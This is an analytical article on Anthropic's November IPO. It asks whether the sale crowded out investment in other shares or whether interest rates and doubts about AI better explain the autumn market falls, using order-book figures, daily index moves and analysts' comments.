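Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the IPO price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and fell 8.5% on the second day (Almazora, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, 2026). Some headlines reported a 14% fall, which was an early premarket figure. By Friday evening, an investor who bought at the first trade had lost a fifth of the money, while one who received shares in the IPO was still ahead.

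The banks took the extra shares from Anthropic almost at once, which may have made the second day slightly worse because they no longer had a reason to support the price by buying shares in the market. Carsten Hesse of the bank Berenberg said investors were "losing an important potential source of buying support", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026).

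### Who ordered the shares

Orders for Anthropic's shares were about twice the number on offer after the first day of the roadshow and six times by the third, according to *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace* (Dina, 2026). By 15 November they were close to seven times the number on offer. A person familiar with the sale said demand was much stronger than SpaceX's had been at the same stage.

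Final orders for Anthropic's shares totaled nearly $500 billion, about twice SpaceX's total. *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes about $400 billion to institutions and close to $100 billion to individuals. Like SpaceX's, these orders were padded and not binding. Ehsan considered the banks' decision to sell more shares at a higher price a better sign of demand. That seems right, because the banks risked a failed first day of trading if they misjudged demand.

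Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individuals, who ordered about $100 billion worth. If they got the full 20%, they received about $16 billion of the basic offering, or a sixth of what they had ordered. Institutions would also have received about a sixth of their orders. Interest among individuals was less widespread than the $100 billion suggests, since most clients who manage their own investments at the fund company Vanguard did not take part, Almazora reported.

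A few very large buyers mattered more. Several investors each ordered $10 billion or more, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026). Bankers told investors that Anthropic would favour its existing backers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Nvidia took about $10 billion of the private sale, and the other buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Targets Up to $3.5 Billion From Japan in U.S. IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic also sought up to $3.5 billion from investors in Japan.

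Much of this money would probably never have gone into Oura or Aggreko. Nvidia does not invest in makers of smart rings, and many individuals wanted Anthropic shares because they knew Claude. If individuals got their full share, institutions had to provide at most about $75 billion, some of it from abroad. The order book did not tie up $500 billion, because investors pay only for the shares they receive. But a fund that doesn't know how many shares it will get may keep extra cash ready, which it can't put into a smaller IPO in the meantime.

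### What crowding out should have done to prices

If investors sold other shares to buy Anthropic's, the prices of those other shares should have fallen when Anthropic's offering became more certain and again just before buyers had to pay. The selling should then have stopped.

| Date | What happened to the sale | Expected if crowding out was strong | What prices did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | AI shares fall | AI shares rose |
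| 19 November | Last full day to raise cash for the IPO | Other shares fall, Anthropic holds up | S&P 500 fell 2.1%, Anthropic closed 17% above its offer price |
| 20 November | Buyers pay | Selling eases | Nvidia fell about 14%, AMD 13% and Anthropic 8.5% |

The rise in October is weak evidence against crowding out. The same prospectus also gave investors their first full look at Anthropic's revenue growth, which was good news for companies that sell chips to AI developers. Their shares could have risen on that news even if a large share sale was holding them back a little.

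Yoshitaka Suda, a strategist at the Japanese bank Nomura, made a forecast in August after meeting 45 investors in Hong Kong. Most were from hedge funds, and many were watching for Anthropic's IPO. 龙 reported in *野村：香港对冲基金看好AI但不敢加仓，Anthropic IPO或触发10月AI抛售潮* that Suda thought AI shares might do well in September, while Anthropic's roadshow raised expectations, and badly in October, as investors took their money out. Shares in space companies had followed that pattern around SpaceX's IPO. He also warned that private investors who had borrowed to buy shares might rush to sell once their losses passed 20%.

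AI shares fell in October, as forecast, but Anthropic's IPO, which was expected to cause the fall, had moved to November. CoreWeave, Alphabet and Intel all fell before the roadshow started. The forecast was probably wrong about the cause, although some investors may have sold early because they still expected an October listing.

### The case for crowding out

The best price evidence for crowding out comes from 19 November. Funds learned on the evening of the 18th how many shares they would get, and the sale closed on the 20th. US share trades settle one business day later, so a fund short of cash could sell other shares on the 19th and have the money in time.

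The market fell sharply that day. The S&P 500 lost 2.1%, the Dow Jones index of large companies 2.2%, and the Nasdaq-100 and the Russell 2000 index of small companies 2.3% each, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Debut and What It Means for AI Spending* (2026). Bad news about AI would normally hurt technology shares more than the rest, so these similar losses look more like investors selling whatever they held. Anthropic's was the one large share they clearly wanted, and it closed well above its offer price.

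Hideyuki Ishiguro, chief strategist at Nomura Asset Management, wrote that investors selling technology shares to buy Anthropic's may have contributed to the recent fall, 金融界 reported on the day of the debut. He expected the mood to improve if the listing went smoothly and the selling pressure eased.

Money also left investments that have nothing to do with AI. Investors withdrew $1.8 billion from funds that hold bitcoin in the three trading days after the IPO, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO Still Draining Money From Crypto a Week Later?* (Daodu, 2026). But that is only about 2% of what Anthropic raised, and most of the withdrawals probably came too late to fund the IPO because buyers had to pay on 20 November. Nervousness among investors would also explain the withdrawals.

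The size of the market's fall is harder to reconcile with crowding out. If the S&P 500 companies were worth about $57 trillion, as interactive investor's earlier estimate implies, they lost about $1.2 trillion on 19 November. Buyers of Anthropic's shares paid $93.5 billion. Selling can lower the value of a market by more than the amount sold, because the new price applies to every share. But even if buyers raised the whole sum by selling US shares, and each dollar of sales lowered the market's value by five dollars, that would account for only about $470 billion, or two-fifths of the day's loss. That $470 billion would also have been less than a fifth of the $2.5 trillion that technology shares lost on 5 November, two weeks before anyone had to pay for Anthropic's shares.

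### The case for interest rates and doubts about AI

The market's moves on 20 November are the best reason to look for another cause. Buyers no longer had to raise cash, so Ishiguro's selling pressure should have started to ease. Instead technology shares fell much further, and Anthropic's fell with them. If investors had been moving money from other technology companies into Anthropic, its shares should have done well. The shared fall points to something that made investors less willing to own any of these companies.

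Singh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $83 IPO*, noted that Nvidia had its own problems that day, including a reported accounting investigation in the US. That alone could explain much of its fall. CNA's *Anthropic IPO fails to calm AI jitters as tech stocks plummet* (2026) attributed the worldwide fall in technology shares to worries about the sector's huge investments and high valuations. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that Asian markets had already dropped by up to 4% early that morning. CNA's *Asian stocks plunge as Anthropic fails to dispel AI fears* (2026) linked those losses to the crisis at Nvidia.

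The autumn's earlier falls fit this explanation too. CoreWeave's bonds fell along with its shares, and a shortage of money among share buyers would not normally raise a company's borrowing costs. Higher interest rates and doubts about whether AI customers will keep paying would lower both bond and share prices. A one-percentage-point rise in the return investors want takes about 9% off the present value of a profit ten years away, roughly 13 times the 0.66-point effect Braun and Larrain found for large IPOs in emerging markets.

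This explanation is weakest for 19 November, when small companies' shares fell as much as technology shares. Higher rates hurt small companies, which often depend on borrowing, but there was no obvious news about rates that day. Stan attributed the day's losses to worries about AI. Investors may also have been selling shares of all kinds after several bad weeks, with US indexes at their lowest in seven months.

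Interest rates and doubts about AI therefore explain market prices over the autumn as a whole much better than Anthropic's IPO does. Crowding out may have added to the fall on 19 November, and perhaps to the selling in the days before it, because a $93.5 billion sale probably drew some money away from other investments.

### Why one listing proves so little

Even a careful study of these dates could miss a real effect. Suppose crowding out lowered the shares most like Anthropic's by 0.66 points compared with the rest, as in Braun and Larrain's results, and that the gap between the two groups normally swings by about two points a day. Researchers could not distinguish that effect from chance with only one listing. They would need about 37 similar listings for the average effect to be twice its standard error. There have been two IPOs of this size, in very different markets.

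Investors had also known about the sale since June. Some could have raised the money gradually over those five months, without noticeably moving prices on any one day. The only real surprise on the evening of 18 November was that Anthropic would sell $17 billion more than its original proposed maximum. A small price reaction the next day would therefore not prove that the whole sale had a small effect.

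Newly listed shares should provide a sharper test than the whole market, because the funds that buy IPOs own a larger share of these companies. CoreWeave, which went public in 2025, is a rough example. It was down 6% before the market opened on 20 November, while Amazon was down 2%, according to *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads* (Moadel, 2026). But CoreWeave has far more debt for its size than Amazon, so it would be expected to fall further on bad news about AI financing anyway. A better comparison would pair each recent IPO with an older company in the same business with similar debt.

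The listing's effect on new IPOs will take longer to judge. Aggreko and Nscale were still waiting to list in late November, and because Thanksgiving fell a week after Anthropic's debut, companies had little chance to launch IPOs straight away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Semafor that week that demand for AI shares was far greater than supply. He plans to sell some himself in 2027.

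Index funds may provide an earlier test. Under Nasdaq's new rule, Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 on about 10 December. Funds that track the index would then have to sell some of their other shares to buy Anthropic's, regardless of their managers' views on AI or interest rates. Traders can also prepare for that date, but the cause of the funds' sales would be known.
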